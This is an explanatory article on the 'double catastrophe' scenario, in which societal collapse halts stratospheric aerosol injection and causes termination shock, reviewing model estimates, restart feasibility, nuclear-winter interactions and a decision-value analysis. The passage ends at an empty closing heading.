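# Jacob Haqq-Misra and the "double catastrophe": geoengineering halted by societal collapse

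## What is the double catastrophe scenario?

The double catastrophe is a scenario in which societal collapse halts geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the Earth's climate on a global scale. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013, *Environment Systems and Decisions*) describes people cooling a warming world by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere until a war or pandemic leaves them unable to continue. The particles then fall out of the sky, and much of the warming they had prevented arrives within years, when survivors are already struggling to feed themselves.

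Seth Baum was the lead author. Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra all belonged to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies events that could seriously harm or destroy humanity. Baum also listed posts at Pennsylvania State University, Columbia University and the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science. Haqq-Misra also worked at Blue Marble, and Maher worked at Bard College's Center for Environmental Policy. The paper cites two works on geoengineering that Haqq-Misra published in 2012, "An ecological compass for planetary engineering" and "Towards integrated ethical and scientific analysis of geoengineering", a research agenda written with Tuana and five other co-authors.

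The scenario runs in four steps.

1. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, and the damage builds demand for a fast remedy. Baum and colleagues expect the demand to come from extreme weather, since events like Hurricane Katrina move public opinion, and from warnings that some part of the climate system, such as a major ice sheet, is about to pass a point of no return.
2. Somebody begins stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), the continuous spraying of reflective particles. It could be a broad coalition of countries or a lone government with a rich backer. Temperatures hold steady. Emissions carry on, so the amount of spraying has to grow.
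3. Society collapses. The authors define societal collapse loosely, as any large-scale decline in a society's capabilities, and the collapses that interest them are the ones that end its ability to continue SAI.
4. The spraying stops, and temperatures climb rapidly toward the level they would have reached without it.

The third step is new. Climate scientists already knew that a sudden stop would bring rapid warming, as Baum acknowledges in *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, Scientific American's plain-language account of the paper. The people doing the spraying would know this too, which is a reason to doubt that they would ever choose to stop. A collapse would stop them anyway by taking away their means to continue. How large the collapse would have to be depends on who is spraying and who could take over.

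Baum and colleagues call the result a double catastrophe because two distinct but linked catastrophes strike at the same time or one right after the other. They cannot rule out that it would permanently end advanced technological civilization, or even kill everyone. They use "scenario" to mean something that could plausibly happen, without claiming that it is likely. They also assume that emissions stay high after SAI begins, since deep cuts would shrink the rebound and make the scenario much less dangerous.

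### How SAI cools, and why it has to continue

According to Poulin (2026), in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo inspired stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). The eruption cooled the Earth's surface by 0.2–0.6 °C over the following year. SAI is one form of SRM, the wider class of methods that cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In the usual proposal, high-flying aircraft would release a gas, most often sulfur dioxide, which turns into tiny particles that reflect a small fraction of incoming sunlight back to space.

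Lee, Visioni and colleagues (2026), in *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur*, simulated SAI in four climate models, releasing sulfur dioxide about 21 km up at 30° north and 30° south. In all four, each million tonnes a year gave roughly 0.1 °C of cooling. If cooling scales linearly, offsetting 2 °C would take about 20 million tonnes a year, which is a large but not absurd amount. Lee and colleagues warn against reading too much into the models' agreement, because the models represent aerosols in similar ways and could share errors.

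Baum and colleagues thought SAI was the most promising form of geoengineering because it would cool the surface quickly enough to prevent an emergency and, by the estimates they cite, could be ready in about a decade and cost as little as several billion dollars a year. Mirrors in orbit would have much the same effect and wouldn't need constant replacement, but they would cost trillions.

SAI dims sunlight but leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans keep acidifying and the atmosphere's heating power keeps growing for as long as emissions continue. Masked warming is the warming that greenhouse gases would cause, at once or within decades, if SAI were not offsetting it. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper about how financial markets might price this risk, traces the danger to a mismatch in timescales. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while the particles are gone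 in one to two years. If a program stops after fifty years, its cooling therefore fades about as quickly as if it had stopped after five, but much more masked warming follows.

Nobody has deployed SAI at scale. Poulin reports that SRM is not yet available for large-scale use and that the best-known private effort is tiny. Make Sunsets, an American start-up that launches balloons, told the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2025 that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulfur dioxide. At the rate in Lee and colleagues' models, a tenth of a degree of cooling would take roughly ten million times that amount every year. Everything known about stopping SAI therefore comes from computer simulations and volcanic eruptions. Eruptions are weaker evidence about a layer of particles that people have maintained for decades, because each eruption is a single pulse that fades by itself.

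### What happens when the spraying stops

*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) examines two delays between the last geoengineering flight and the resulting warming.

The particles take time to fall. Measurements after large eruptions suggest an e-folding time of about one year, which means that 1/e, or 37%, of the particles would remain a year after spraying stopped. The share left after *t* years is e^(−*t*), so 98% would remain after a week, 92% after a month, and half after a little over eight months. Baum and colleagues put the particles' lifetime at about five years, while other sources put it at one or two. By the formula, about 14% would remain after two years and less than 1% after five, so these estimates mostly reflect different ideas of when the particles count as gone.

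Temperature then lags behind the loss of the particles because the oceans warm slowly. Parker and Irvine take their numbers from simulations in which modelers instantly quadrupled carbon dioxide. About a quarter of the eventual warming occurred within a year, half within a decade, and three quarters within a century.

Suppose SAI is masking 2 °C of eventual warming when it stops for good. The planet barely warms for the first few months. It warms by roughly 0.5 °C over the first couple of years, and the total reaches about 1 °C after ten years. Warming from new emissions adds to this. At 0.2 °C per decade, about the peak rate in an optimistic emissions scenario, the ten-year total would be 1.2 °C.

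That example is on the gentle side. It counts as masked warming the part that the deep ocean would have delayed for centuries anyway. One can also measure the gap between the cooled world and the same world without SAI on the day of the stop, and this gap closes faster. Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*, compared 11 climate models in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year while a dimmer sun offset it. After 50 years they switched the sun back to full strength. Every model warmed rapidly, and the gap shrank with an average e-folding time of 6.3 years. At that pace about 80% of it closes in ten years, so a 2 °C gap would bring some 1.6 °C in the first decade. (A dimmed sun can come back overnight, which real particles would not allow, so the very first year in these runs is too abrupt.)

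In their 2013 paper, Baum and colleagues write of warming on the order of 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate at the time. Their temperature curves come from simulations that Matthews and Caldeira published in 2007, using a scenario called A2 in which emissions keep rising steeply. Caldeira gave the press a higher figure. According to a Scientific American report on the simulations, warming could reach 20 times the then-current 0.2 °C per decade, or 4 °C per decade.

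Most other estimates are lower. Ross and Matthews (2009), in *Climate engineering and the risk of rapid climate change*, ran a simple climate model about 40 times with a mid-range emissions scenario, varying how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide. They started the engineered cooling in 2020 and removed it in 2060. The modeled planet warmed by 1.0–1.7 °C in the first decade afterward, most likely 1.3 °C. In the second decade, the most likely warming fell to 0.33 °C, barely above the 0.29 °C expected without geoengineering. Matthews co-wrote both the 2007 and 2009 studies, and the 2013 paper does not cite the later, lower estimate.

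Some of the spread in the warming estimates comes from mixing peaks with averages. In Ross and Matthews' runs, the most likely warming in the worst single year was just under 0.5 °C. That is equivalent to nearly 5 °C per decade, but the rate lasted only briefly. Caldeira's "up to" 20 times may well be such a peak, and Baum and colleagues do not specify whether their 2 °C is a peak or a ten-year average.

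The rest comes from how much warming SAI is masking. Jones and colleagues found that the planet warmed on average about four times as fast after SAI stopped as it did under rising carbon dioxide alone, which works out at a little under 1.2 °C for the decade. In their models, SAI was masking only about 1.2 °C when it ended. A sustained 2 °C per decade would require it to mask around 2.5 °C, or about 4 °C counting the eventual warming. This fits Caldeira's illustration, which asked readers to imagine that "the earth wanted to be four degrees warmer" when the system failed.

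Newer studies tend to start from less extreme scenarios. Lee and colleagues use a middle-of-the-road emissions path because, among the standard scenarios, it comes closest to what governments have pledged for the next few decades. *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026), from the information site SRM360, describes a stop based on Farley, MacMartin and colleagues' *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection* (2024). In its scenario, SAI begins in 2035 and holds warming at 1.5 °C. If SAI stops permanently some decades later, temperatures rebound over about a decade toward the level they would have reached without it, at several times the rate of ordinary climate change.

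So 2 °C per decade is best read as a high-end figure for a world that has masked a lot of warming. For a program that has run for 40 or 50 years under moderate emissions, the evidence better supports warming of 1 to 1.7 °C in the first decade after the program stops. The scenario does not depend on the higher figure, because even the low estimates for a sudden stop are double the fastest warming expected without SAI. Parker and Irvine put that rate at about 0.5 °C per decade in a very-high-emissions future.

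### When a stop becomes a termination shock

The rapid warming is usually called termination shock. Parker and Irvine define it as a rapid and substantial rise in global temperatures after SRM stops, and they show that a stop must meet three conditions to cause it.

A sudden stop would do serious harm only if SAI were masking a lot of warming. They use a suggested limit of 0.2 °C of extra warming per decade. About half the eventual warming arrives in the first ten years after a stop, so a program would have to be masking more than about 0.4 °C to exceed that limit. Below that level, operators could switch SAI off overnight without much harm, so a new program could be stopped safely for some years.

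The stop also has to be sudden. Under the same limit of 0.2 °C per decade, operators would need a century to wind down an SAI program that masks 2 °C of warming. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) models the end of SRM as a steady five-year phase-out and still classes it as a rapid cessation, which seems right by this measure.

The spraying also has to stay off. Because the particles linger and the oceans respond slowly, restarting SAI at its old level within several months would prevent most of the warming. Even a longer gap need not be disastrous. SRM360 cites a finding by Farley and colleagues that a one-year interruption to a large program would lose about 20% of the cooling, which would return soon after the flights resumed. In the 2 °C example, that is a temporary 0.4 °C of warming. Other methods leave less time to restart. Spraying sea salt to brighten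 clouds over the ocean, for instance, would lose its effect on the clouds within days, though the planet would still take weeks or longer to warm substantially.

Baum and colleagues call "intermittency" what later writers call termination shock. The term is a little unfortunate because it suggests spraying that stops and starts, and a prompt restart does little damage. For their scenario to occur, a collapse must ground the flights and prevent anyone else in the world from replacing them until well after the buffer period has run out.

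## Would a collapse stop the injections, and would the warming make it worse?

Baum and colleagues consider several programs, of which the easiest to stop is one run by a single government against the wishes of most others. Their example is Tuvalu, a low-lying island country that might use SAI to save itself from rising seas, perhaps with a wealthy backer's money. A disease outbreak, an economic crash or a natural disaster in one country could end such a program. It could also end without a collapse if the backer ran out of money or other countries forced the operators to stop.

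A stop of this kind probably wouldn't lead to a double catastrophe. The rest of the world would still have its aircraft and farms, and another government could take over the spraying. Baum and colleagues point out that even opponents of SAI would have a reason to do so, because they could then phase it out slowly and avoid the sudden warming. A short-lived program would also have masked less warming.

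A broad coalition would be much harder to stop. If many of its members could run SAI on their own, a collapse would have to disable all of them. Baum and colleagues think that neither World War I and the 1918 flu combined nor World War II would have been enough, because major industrial countries such as the United States kept plenty of technological capacity. They argue that a pandemic today could be worse than the 1918 flu because travel spreads disease faster and biotechnology makes it easier to design new pathogens. The other possible cause they give for such a collapse is nuclear war, which terrorists might trigger by setting off a stolen bomb that the United States or Russia blames on the other.

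A durable coalition could keep spraying for decades while emissions rose, so the program hardest to stop would also do the most damage if it stopped. The spraying might also help cause the collapse. If the countries that suffer most from heat joined together to cool the planet, Russia might object, because warmth could benefit its farming and Arctic shipping. Baum and colleagues can imagine such a dispute contributing to a major war.

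### Could the survivors afford it?

Parker and Irvine traced how different events could stop SAI for long enough to matter. Sabotage would be difficult because a sizable program would need hundreds of aircraft, probably flying from many airfields. Attackers would have to hit many places at once, which a cyberattack might do, and then prevent repairs for months.

A deliberate stop looks even less likely. Opponents of SAI would have to win power, prefer a sudden stop to a gradual one, and impose that choice on every other country able to spray. Parker and Irvine compare such opponents to people who oppose a nuclear power plant, few of whom would want to close it by causing a meltdown.

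They then ask how poor the world would have to become before it couldn't pay. They assume that a very large program costs $50 billion in its first year, when operators have to buy the hardware, and $12.5 billion a year to run. They count the program as unaffordable if it would cost more than 1% of the combined output of the world's 20 largest economies, which they put at nearly $62 trillion. For the first-year cost to reach that limit, output would have to fall to $5 trillion, a drop of about 92%. If the aircraft survived and only the running costs remained, output would have to fall to $1.25 trillion, a drop of 98%.

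Parker and Irvine calculate that the United States or China could lose 70% of its output and still run SAI alone for less than 1% of what was left. The crises they cite from the last century caused far smaller losses. European output fell by 13% during World War I and the Spanish flu, by 8% in the Great Depression and by 21% in World War II.

This is good evidence about familiar wars and depressions, but weaker evidence about a collapse. Survivors might have the money to continue the injections but lack the working airfields, jet fuel, spare parts, sulfur or pilots. A rich country that had lost its refineries couldn't buy fuel from a neighbor that had lost its own. A country that had lost nine tenths of its output would also be struggling to feed people, and 1% of what remained might seem like a lot to spend on injections.

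Parker and Irvine accept that an asteroid strike, a global nuclear war or a catastrophic pandemic could end SAI, however much people wanted to continue it. Spare aircraft would not help if nobody could fly them. They roughly agree with Baum and colleagues about how large a disaster it would take to stop SAI. They are less alarmed because they think a well-designed program would withstand anything smaller, and because modern farming and medicine would break down in the same disaster, which would also kill people.

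Their reassurance also depends on several countries keeping aircraft ready. They think it would be "absurdly reckless" not to, but they admit that governments have neglected obvious precautions before, such as the flood defenses in New Orleans.

### Would anyone restart it in time?

Governments may not do something even if they can afford it. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, give the example of COVID-19 vaccines. They cite an estimate that three billion extra doses would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of $18–120 billion. That is a return of at least 145 to one, yet production remained far too low.

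The comparison is imperfect because vaccinating the world takes cooperation among many governments, and much of the benefit goes to people in other countries. Restarting SAI could take just one capable government, which would be protecting its own harvests along with everyone else's. But vaccine production faltered even though factories, banks and airlines still worked. After a much deadlier pandemic, the people in charge would spend the few months they had to restart the flights trying to keep hospitals open.

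Tang and Kemp also describe how a solar storm could ground every fleet at once without first killing much of the population. The Carrington Event, a solar storm that struck the Earth in 1859, remains the benchmark for extreme space weather. Tang and Kemp expect a storm of that size today to cause widespread electrical failures for months and possibly years. Satellite navigation could be out for several months. Charged particles can corrupt the memory of aircraft computers, and limits on radiation exposure would restrict flying at high altitude, where SAI aircraft would have to fly. The worst of the storm could arrive with less than a day's warning.

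Parker and Irvine's main safeguard is to spread aircraft among many countries, which works against an earthquake or a civil war but much less against a solar storm that damages electronics everywhere. Tang and Kemp conclude that termination shock would be "highly likely" after such a storm, but they found no research on what one would do to an SAI program and inferred this from damage to aviation and power grids in general. The radiation would pass quickly, so the outcome would depend on whether electricity, navigation and fuel supplies recovered within the buffer period. An outage of "months to years" could be shorter or longer than that period.

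Baum and colleagues' first claim therefore holds up conditionally. If several countries can spray, only a global disaster would stop them all, though it might mainly break machines rather than kill people. A much smaller disaster might be enough if only one or two countries can spray.

### Farming by hand in a warming world

Baum and colleagues consider a scenario in which the spraying stops for good after a pandemic kills a large share of humanity and ends trade between regions. They expect rural communities far from the initial disaster to do best, because people there already know how to grow food, while members of the elite who had waited out the disaster in bunkers might not.

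At first the survivors can use stored fuel and fertilizer. As these run out, they go back to working by hand and their harvests shrink. Baum and colleagues think the survivors would probably cope if nothing else went wrong, as people did for most of history.

Then the warming makes hot spells longer and more frequent, and a few days of high heat while crops are setting seed or fruit can ruin a harvest. But hot spells don't strike every region every year, so people could store food in good years, and trade some of it if trade had resumed.

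The speed of the change worries Baum and colleagues more. Farmers might not know what to plant, because last year's weather would be a poor guide to this year's and the climate scientists who could have advised them would be gone. Even if they knew what to plant, they might not have the seed, and the right crop for a region could change every few years. In the extreme case, no existing crop would suit a given season. A worldwide failure of the food supply is the most obvious way the double catastrophe could end in permanent destruction or extinction.

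Baum and colleagues call this "an exploratory discussion, not a definitive conclusion", and they did not model any crops. They also assume warming of several degrees per decade, well above the more likely 1 to 1.7 °C. At 1.3 °C per decade, each year is on average 0.13 °C warmer than the one before, which is small compared with the usual difference between one summer and the next. The worst single year might bring 0.5 °C of warming. Farmers who save their own seed could still fall behind the changing climate over ten or twenty years, but each new season would baffle people only at the high-end rate.

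A later paper, *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas*, estimates how much yields would fall if farms had less fuel and fertilizer, by comparing them with places that have a similar climate but where farmers already use less. The most productive areas lose the most, while yields that are already low tend to hold steady and sometimes rise. This fits Baum and colleagues' guess about who would be best placed, since people who never relied on much fertilizer would lose less when it runs out.

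Xia, Robock and colleagues (2014), in *Solar radiation management impacts on agriculture in China*, took ten climate models' results from the same dimmed-sun experiment that Jones and colleagues analyzed and fed them into a crop model. China's simulated maize harvest was 11.9% smaller in the 15 years after the dimming stopped than in the last 15 years of dimming, with losses ranging from 7.6% to 17.7% across the climate models. The simulated rice harvest barely changed.

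The simulated farmers plant the same varieties on the same dates every year, as survivors might if they didn't know what to change. But they receive 150 kg of fertilizer per hectare every year, which survivors would not. The 11.9% loss is relative to the cooled years. Over the same 15 years in a world that had never dimmed the sun, maize harvests were slightly smaller than after the stop, and rice harvests were the same. So the stop mostly removed a benefit of the cooling, and these results don't show that farmers ended up worse off than if the injections had never started.

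Yang, Dobbie and colleagues (2016), in *Potential negative consequences of geoengineering on crop production*, found that SAI lowered peanut yields by up to 20% in parts of India, compared with the same emissions and no SAI. Yields recovered after the spraying stopped. This is only partly reassuring, because SAI ends in 2069 in their scenario and their comparison begins in 2080. The comparison therefore leaves out the first decade, when most of the rapid warming happens.

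A 12% smaller maize harvest would be a serious loss for people who farm by hand and have little to spare, but it is far from the worldwide crop failure in Baum and colleagues' worst case. Results for three crops in two countries can't rule out such a failure, especially as neither study accounts for farmers losing fertilizer or trade. For now, the crop models support the prediction of more hunger after a collapse, but the idea that this would lead to extinction is still speculation.

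### After a nuclear war

A nuclear war would also change the climate, because soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the surface, an effect called nuclear winter. Baum and colleagues expect survivors to face a rapid drop in temperature, then a rapid rise as the soot and the SAI particles both clear. They think this could be at least as hard to survive as the pandemic version, but they left the details to climate modelers.

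In a July 2022 thread on a geoengineering mailing list, *Nuclear Winter and SRM (including termination shock)*, Gideon Futerman asked whether stopping SAI would make a nuclear winter worse or milder. He was studying unlikely but extreme risks of SRM for the RESILIENCER Project. Alan Robock, a Rutgers University climate scientist who works on nuclear winter and co-wrote the Chinese crop study, replied that soot would last for many years and overwhelm any effect of the shorter-lived SAI particles. When Futerman suggested a program masking 3 °C of warming, Robock answered that nobody was proposing that much.

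Futerman (2022) followed up in August with a rough calculation. He assumed a regional war that puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. At its peak, the soot cuts the energy reaching the planet by 15 watts per square meter, and its effect fades with an e-folding time of 4.6 years. Before the war, SAI was blocking 4 watts per square meter, roughly enough to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. The effect of SAI fades with an e-folding time of one year.

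The useful comparison is with the day before the war, because that is the climate people had adapted to. After *t* years, a world that never used SAI has changed by −15e^(−*t*/4.6) watts per square meter. A world that loses its SAI has changed by −15e^(−*t*/4.6) + 4(1 − e^(−*t*)), where the second term is the warming influence that SAI no longer cancels. (One of Futerman's formulas has a 3 where his stated assumptions call for a 4. The table uses 4.)

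| Years after the war | Change without SAI (watts per square meter) | Change if SAI stops (watts per square meter) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15.0 | −15.0 |
| 1 | −12.1 | −9.5 |
| 3 | −7.8 | −4.0 |
| 6 | −4.1 | −0.1 |
| 10 | −1.7 | +2.3 |

Futerman concentrated on the first year, when losing SAI makes the change about a fifth smaller (his rounder numbers give a sixth). He read this as evidence against the double catastrophe. If we extend his equations beyond that year, the advantage grows for a while and then shrinks. After six years the remaining soot only just offsets the missing SAI, and from then on the planet is heading for a warmer climate than it had before the war. Temperatures would lag behind these figures.

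So Robock's answer is right about the first years, but for a war of this size it doesn't cover what comes later. A larger war would produce more soot and delay the warming longer. The climate effects also last about six years in the simulations described in the University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, though these don't include SAI.

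Tang and Kemp expect SAI to make the early part of a nuclear winter worse, which seems to contradict the table because they are making a different comparison. A world with SAI starts out cooler than one without it, and for a year or two the leftover particles would dim the sun on top of the soot. Farmers could therefore face colder growing seasons than without SAI, even though the temperature drop from what they were used to would be smaller. Tang and Kemp found separate climate models of nuclear war and of stopped SAI, but none that combined the two, and no such simulation seems to have appeared since.

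Douglas MacMartin, who co-wrote the 2024 study of interrupted SAI, agreed in the thread that termination would help at first and do harm later if nobody could restart the injections. But he doubted that it would ever matter much. If civilization survived a regional war, he saw no reason why people couldn't resume spraying in a year or two. He thought a war severe enough to prevent that would already be so terrible that termination would not make it appreciably worse.

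Futerman's numbers support MacMartin's position in the case of a regional nuclear war. Nobody would want to cool the planet further during a nuclear winter, and in the table the warming doesn't exceed the soot's cooling for six years. Survivors would therefore have years to get aircraft flying again, compared with months after a pandemic. Tang and Kemp doubt that a shattered and distrustful world would manage it, since the war could destroy the aircraft and governments would put food first. These are good reasons to expect no restart within six months of the war, but they are weaker over six years.

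MacMartin and Futerman disagreed mainly about the larger war. MacMartin thought that with six billion dead, it hardly mattered whether the final toll was 6.01 billion or 6.5 billion. Futerman replied that the difference between 6 billion and 6.1 billion is still 100 million people. He added that a small extra burden could decide whether the survivors ever rebuilt, and that even a 10% lower chance of recovery might be vital. Whether termination would hinder recovery is the right question for anyone who, like Baum and colleagues, considers permanent destruction worse than any other loss, but nobody has shown that it would lower the odds by 10% or any other amount. MacMartin doubted that anyone could work out the difference in deaths, and thought SAI would matter much more through its effect on whether a nuclear war happened.

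## When does the scenario count against geoengineering?

Baum and colleagues would use SAI only if it lowered the probability of permanent destruction, in which advanced technological civilization ends for good. The choice depends on whether climate change alone or a double catastrophe is more likely to cause it. A plain-language summary of the paper on the site of IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, adds the conditions that the goal is to minimize global catastrophic risk and that SAI is the best form of geoengineering.

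### Why only permanent destruction counts

Baum and colleagues start from expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. They think permanent destruction (PD) dominates this sum because it would remove so much of the future. People stuck on Earth without advanced technology would die out in about five billion years at the latest, when changes in the Sun make the planet uninhabitable. A civilization that could colonize space might last many orders of magnitude longer.

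So they give survival a single expected value, EV(X), with or without SAI, and count permanent destruction as zero. Write P(PD|SAI) for the probability of permanent destruction if people use SAI, and P(PD|N) for the probability if they don't. The expected gain from SAI is then roughly

[1 − P(PD|SAI)] × EV(X) − [1 − P(PD|N)] × EV(X) = EV(X) × [P(PD|N) − P(PD|SAI)].

If survival has positive value, the sign depends only on the last bracket. Baum and colleagues call that bracket the decision value, DV, and would use SAI if it is positive. They don't need to estimate what the future is worth, which helps because they think EV(X) could be infinite. Their rule is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome.

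The simplification leaves out famines, submerged cities and lost species unless they change the odds of permanent destruction. A program that saved a hundred million lives would fail the test if it raised those odds by one in a million.

Somebody who cares more about the next two centuries than the next billion years would count those harms, and SAI would look better for as long as it kept working. Riley Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad describes another objection. Thorstad denies that making extinction slightly less likely would be by far the best use of our resources, even if the future could be vast. If the risks stay severe, civilization probably won't last long anyway, so surviving one of them gains less than it seems.

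A very cautious person might reject the rule for the opposite reason and choose the option with the better worst case, however unlikely that case is. Tang and Kemp mention this approach, which is called maximin. They expect SAI to make the likely climate outcomes milder and the unlikely ones much more severe, so someone using maximin would reject SAI no matter how rare double catastrophes were.

### The equation

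Baum and colleagues divide the future into five cases. Two of them can happen without SAI:

- R is ordinary ("regular") climate change.
- C is climate change plus a separate catastrophe, of a kind that would have stopped SAI if anyone had been using it.

The other three can happen with SAI:

- S is success, meaning that the spraying continues for as long as people need it.
- A is termination alone, without a collapse.
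- D is the double catastrophe.

They expect S to be the safest case, followed by R, with D the most dangerous. A and C fall somewhere between R and D, and ranking them would require knowing what the catastrophe in C was. To get the total risk without SAI, they multiply each case's probability by its chance of permanent destruction and add up the results:

P(PD|N) = P(R)P(PD|R) + P(C)P(PD|C).

The total risk with SAI works the same way:

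P(PD|SAI) = P(D)P(PD|D) + P(A)P(PD|A) + P(S)P(PD|S).

DV is the first total minus the second.

Three assumptions shorten this. P(PD|S) is close to zero, because successful SAI would prevent most of the danger. P(A) is also close to zero, because people able to keep spraying would have every reason to do so. And P(C) equals P(D), since both involve the same war or pandemic. Dropping the two small terms and replacing P(C) with P(D) leaves

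DV ≈ P(R)P(PD|R) − P(D)[P(PD|D) − P(PD|C)].

Whether the scenario counts against stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) depends on two probabilities. The first is the chance that ordinary climate change would destroy civilization and SAI would prevent it. The second is the chance that a collapse destroys civilization only because termination shock follows. A catastrophe that would have ended civilization anyway doesn't count against SAI.

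Baum and colleagues write the second term differently, as P(D\*)P(PD|D), where D\* covers the catastrophes that cause permanent destruction when doubled but not on their own. By that definition, a D\* catastrophe in a world with SAI is certain to cause permanent destruction, so the second factor should be 1 and the term should just be P(D\*). Using the overall P(PD|D) instead counts the same uncertainty twice and makes SAI look too safe. The paper's verbal discussion relies on P(D\*), so the error doesn't affect it.

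They are less sure that D is always worse than C. A society that had used SAI might be stronger when the catastrophe struck, and the survivors might restart the spraying before the heat had melted any ice sheets. They still think D is probably worse. But they also assume that losing SAI would almost never save a civilization that the catastrophe alone would have destroyed. That is doubtful for nuclear war, because losing SAI could soften the first years of a nuclear winter.

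### An invented example

All the probabilities in this table are made up to show how the rule works.

| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of PD in that case | Contribution to PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: ordinary climate change | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| C: catastrophe without SAI | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| **Total without SAI** | | | **0.8%** |
| S: successful SAI | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| A: termination alone | 0% | n/a | 0% |
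| D: double catastrophe | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| **Total with SAI** | | | **1.0%** |

DV is −0.2 percentage points, which counts against SAI even though it works perfectly four times out of five. The short form gives the same answer: 0.4% − 20% × (5% − 2%) = −0.2%. The second term, which equals 0.6%, is P(D\*). Read literally, the paper's last equation requires multiplying P(D\*) by P(PD|D), which is 5%. That would reduce the term to 0.03% and make DV positive, at +0.37 percentage points.

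The answer also reverses if SAI makes the other catastrophe less likely. Suppose cooler summers lead to fewer failed harvests and wars, lowering the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 14%. The total with SAI is then 14% × 5% = 0.7%, and DV is +0.1 points. If disputes over how much to cool the planet instead raised the chance to 25%, DV would be −0.45 points.

Baum and colleagues leave this effect for future research, along with whether SAI would lead people to emit more or less. The effect could easily decide whether the scenario counts against geoengineering, as MacMartin argued about nuclear war in *Nuclear Winter and SRM (including termination shock)*.

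### How likely are the disasters?

Baum and colleagues cite Martin Hellman's 2008 estimate that the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 1% a year. Tang and Kemp cite a model-based estimate, drawn from historical data, of 0.9% a year for an inadvertent one. If either probability stayed constant, the chance of at least one such war during a 50-year program would be between 36% and 40%. It would pass the 20% used in the invented example in less than 25 years.

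Estimates of the chance of a large solar storm vary far more. Tang and Kemp found figures from 0.46% to 20.3% for the next decade or so, or about 2% to 68% over 50 years.

These numbers make a disaster during a long program hard to dismiss as remote, but they don't give P(D\*). Baum and colleagues offer Hellman's figure as an example of the kind of estimate they need, but it covers every US–Russia nuclear war, including wars that civilization would survive even after losing SAI and wars that would destroy civilization with or without SAI. In the invented example, only three catastrophes in every hundred belong to D\*.

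Nobody has a good estimate of how much termination adds to the odds of permanent destruction after a collapse. Participants in a 2023 workshop at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge thought that SRM as a whole could both add to global catastrophic risk and reduce it. According to the workshop's report, the uncertainties were also too great to determine which effect was larger.

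### Enduring climate change to stay alive

Baum and colleagues think it quite plausible that climate change alone would be unlikely to end civilization. In that case, the usual argument for SAI becomes an argument against it. People would have to put up with heat, floods and poor harvests that SAI could have prevented, because using it would expose civilization to a double catastrophe.

The rule can exclude SAI even when both dangers are tiny. Suppose climate change alone had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing permanent destruction, and SAI had a 2 in 100,000 chance. The rule would exclude SAI, even though SAI would almost certainly make life better for billions of people. Baum and colleagues agree that strict expected value reasoning leads to this conclusion, but doubt that people suffering badly from climate change would accept it.

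Baum and colleagues extend that doubt to research. Supporters often describe SAI research as insurance, since it would give future governments an option if warming turned out worse than expected. But if using SAI would be a mistake, and governments in a much hotter world would be tempted to use it anyway, then developing it now would give them the means to make that mistake. Baum and colleagues compare the situation to that of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to his ship so that he could hear the Sirens' song without going to his death. On those assumptions, they write, the right decision is to abstain from SAI research and development.

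The analogy is weak in two ways. Ulysses knew what the Sirens would do, but nobody knows whether DV is positive or negative, and research is one way to find out. He also had a crew who would obey him, whereas a country that gives up research cannot bind other countries. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue argue in *The Geoengineering Put* that people who expect a catastrophe from geoengineering have a strong reason to support research. A government facing mass deaths from heat has an incentive to spray, but evidence that spraying would leave its country worse off might change its mind.

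Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, starts from nearly the same ethical premise as Baum and colleagues, that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important, and tentatively supports research. He calls the premise controversial. He estimates the existential risk from climate change's environmental effects at from under 1% to 3.5%, thinks SAI could eliminate it, and considers the risk of termination shock overstated.

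In the invented example, raising P(PD|R) from 0.5% to 1% changes DV from −0.2 to +0.2 points. Both probabilities fall within Halstead's range, so his estimate of the climate risk can't settle whether the scenario counts against geoengineering, even if everyone accepts it.

Halstead worries more about conflict between countries. He explained in a comment under *Climate change geoengineering and existential risk*, a post announcing the paper, that governments would have to agree on SAI for decades, perhaps a century, while its effects differed from region to region. Victims of bad weather would be angry whether or not SAI had caused it. Halstead concludes that the decision about research is a case of "complex cluelessness". Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*, quote his explanation that the term means there is a plausible case on each side and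 no clear way to weigh them. He tentatively supports research that concentrates at first on governance and security.

He later changed his mind. In *The case for delaying solar geoengineering research*, he argues for waiting until around the middle of the century. He expects that using SAI would require the agreement of all the major powers, and that Russia would refuse until warming reached perhaps 3–4 °C. Even under very high emissions, 4 °C is at least 50 years away, so research that began in mid-century would still leave 20 years to prepare. Starting research now could weaken the commitment to cutting emissions and might reveal dangerous new ways to manipulate the weather.

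This position is easier to defend than the Ulysses argument, because it only requires that waiting does little harm. It depends heavily on the claim that nobody would go ahead without Russia. Baum and colleagues took seriously the possibility that one small country and a rich backer would do so, and Hartzmark and Shue expect the incentive to act alone to grow as the planet warms.

### What to do without knowing the answer

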